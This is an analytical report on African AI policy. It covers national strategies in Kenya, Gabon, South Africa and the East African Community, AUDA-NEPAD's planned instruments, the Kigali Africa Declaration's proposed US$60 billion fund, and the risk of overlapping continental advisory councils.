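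Kenya's plan sets a specific target, which the 2025 roadmap mostly does not. According to Williams, the government intends to lay more than 100,000 km of optic fibre by 2027. It has already connected the country's 47 counties and is now extending the network to 1,450 sub-counties.

Other governments are still drafting their strategies. Officials and development partners in Gabon have reviewed a draft for 2026–2030, according to Whitehead's *Gabon Moves to Finalise National AI Strategy for 2026–2030* (2026). The East African Community has a draft regional strategy before its ministers, according to Whitehead's *East African Community Moves Towards Regional AI Strategy* (2026). A regional strategy could help with harmonisation, since a bloc has fewer governments to align than the AU, but it would also give members one more text to reconcile with the Commission's strategy and AUDA-NEPAD's roadmap.

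South Africa, where AUDA-NEPAD has its headquarters, withdrew its AI policy in April 2026 and is missing from a World Bank map of economies with a national AI strategy, according to Whitehead's *South Africa Left Off World Bank's Global AI Strategy Map* (2026). The country nonetheless has 726 of Africa's more than 2,400 organisations working on AI, the most of any country, according to figures in the Continental AI Strategy.

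It is hard to say how much of this progress is due to the AU. Williams presents the national plans as a sign that states are acting on the AU's continental guidance. That guidance cannot explain Rwanda's AI policy, which dates from 2023, and the Commission recorded in 2024 that Kenya and Nigeria had already taken significant steps. The AU may have encouraged Kenya and Nigeria to finish, but they did not start because of its strategy. AUDA-NEPAD's IDRC-funded initiative was meant to help member states use AI responsibly, but that aim does not show which national strategies it helped to write.

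AUDA-NEPAD's own four instruments were all still plans when it issued the roadmap in February 2025. It described the investment fund as "proposed", the readiness index as "to be developed", and the dashboard and advisory council as yet to be established. The roadmap does not show whether any of them has started since.

### The Africa Declaration and its US$60 billion fund

On 4 April 2025, two months after the date on the 2025 roadmap, African leaders meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, announced a much larger plan, the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence. Its text appears in AI Expo Africa's *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The leaders wanted to use AI to make African economies more competitive, to make Africa a leader in trustworthy AI, and to promote the responsible development and governance of AI. These aims are close to those of the Commission and AUDA-NEPAD.

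Reports differ on how many countries signed. Owili's *African countries agree on $60B AI development fund* gives 54, while News Ghana's *Africa’s US$60 Billion AI Dream Confronts Governance Reality* (2026) gives 52. Either figure would include nearly every AU member.

The proposed US$60 billion Africa AI Fund would amount to about US$41 per person, based on the Commission's figure of 1.46 billion people in Africa. The New Times reported that a speaker at the summit called the sum an ambition, which is more accurate than calling it agreed funding.

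Nine months later, in January 2026, News Ghana reported that the fund remained "largely on paper". It was still unclear who would contribute, how the fund would operate and how its managers would prevent corruption. If the contributors were unknown, the fund had probably raised little of its target. AUDA-NEPAD's funds are far smaller, but they have a proposed home and a body that has offered to raise the money.

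In February 2026, at a forum in Nairobi, the African Development Bank (2026) and the UN Development Programme launched a different plan, the AI 10 Billion Initiative, which aims to raise up to US$10 billion and create 40 million jobs by 2035. That works out at US$250 per job at most, which is very little unless the money attracts much more investment or the 40 million includes jobs that AI only supports indirectly. It is unclear whether any of the money would count towards the Kigali target.

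The Kigali summit also added another expert body, an Africa AI Council that Smart Africa was trying to set up, The New Times reported. Paulin Basinga, Africa director at the Gates Foundation, called the council "a bold and necessary platform" (TechArena, 2025). Shikoh Gitau, head of the technology firm Qhala, welcomed the declaration because African AI was "fragmented and underfunded", Owili reported. The new council could make the fragmentation worse, because the Commission had already planned an Advisory Board on AI and AUDA-NEPAD an AI Governance Advisory Council. All three would operate across the continent, and a government that received conflicting advice would have no obvious way to decide which body to follow.
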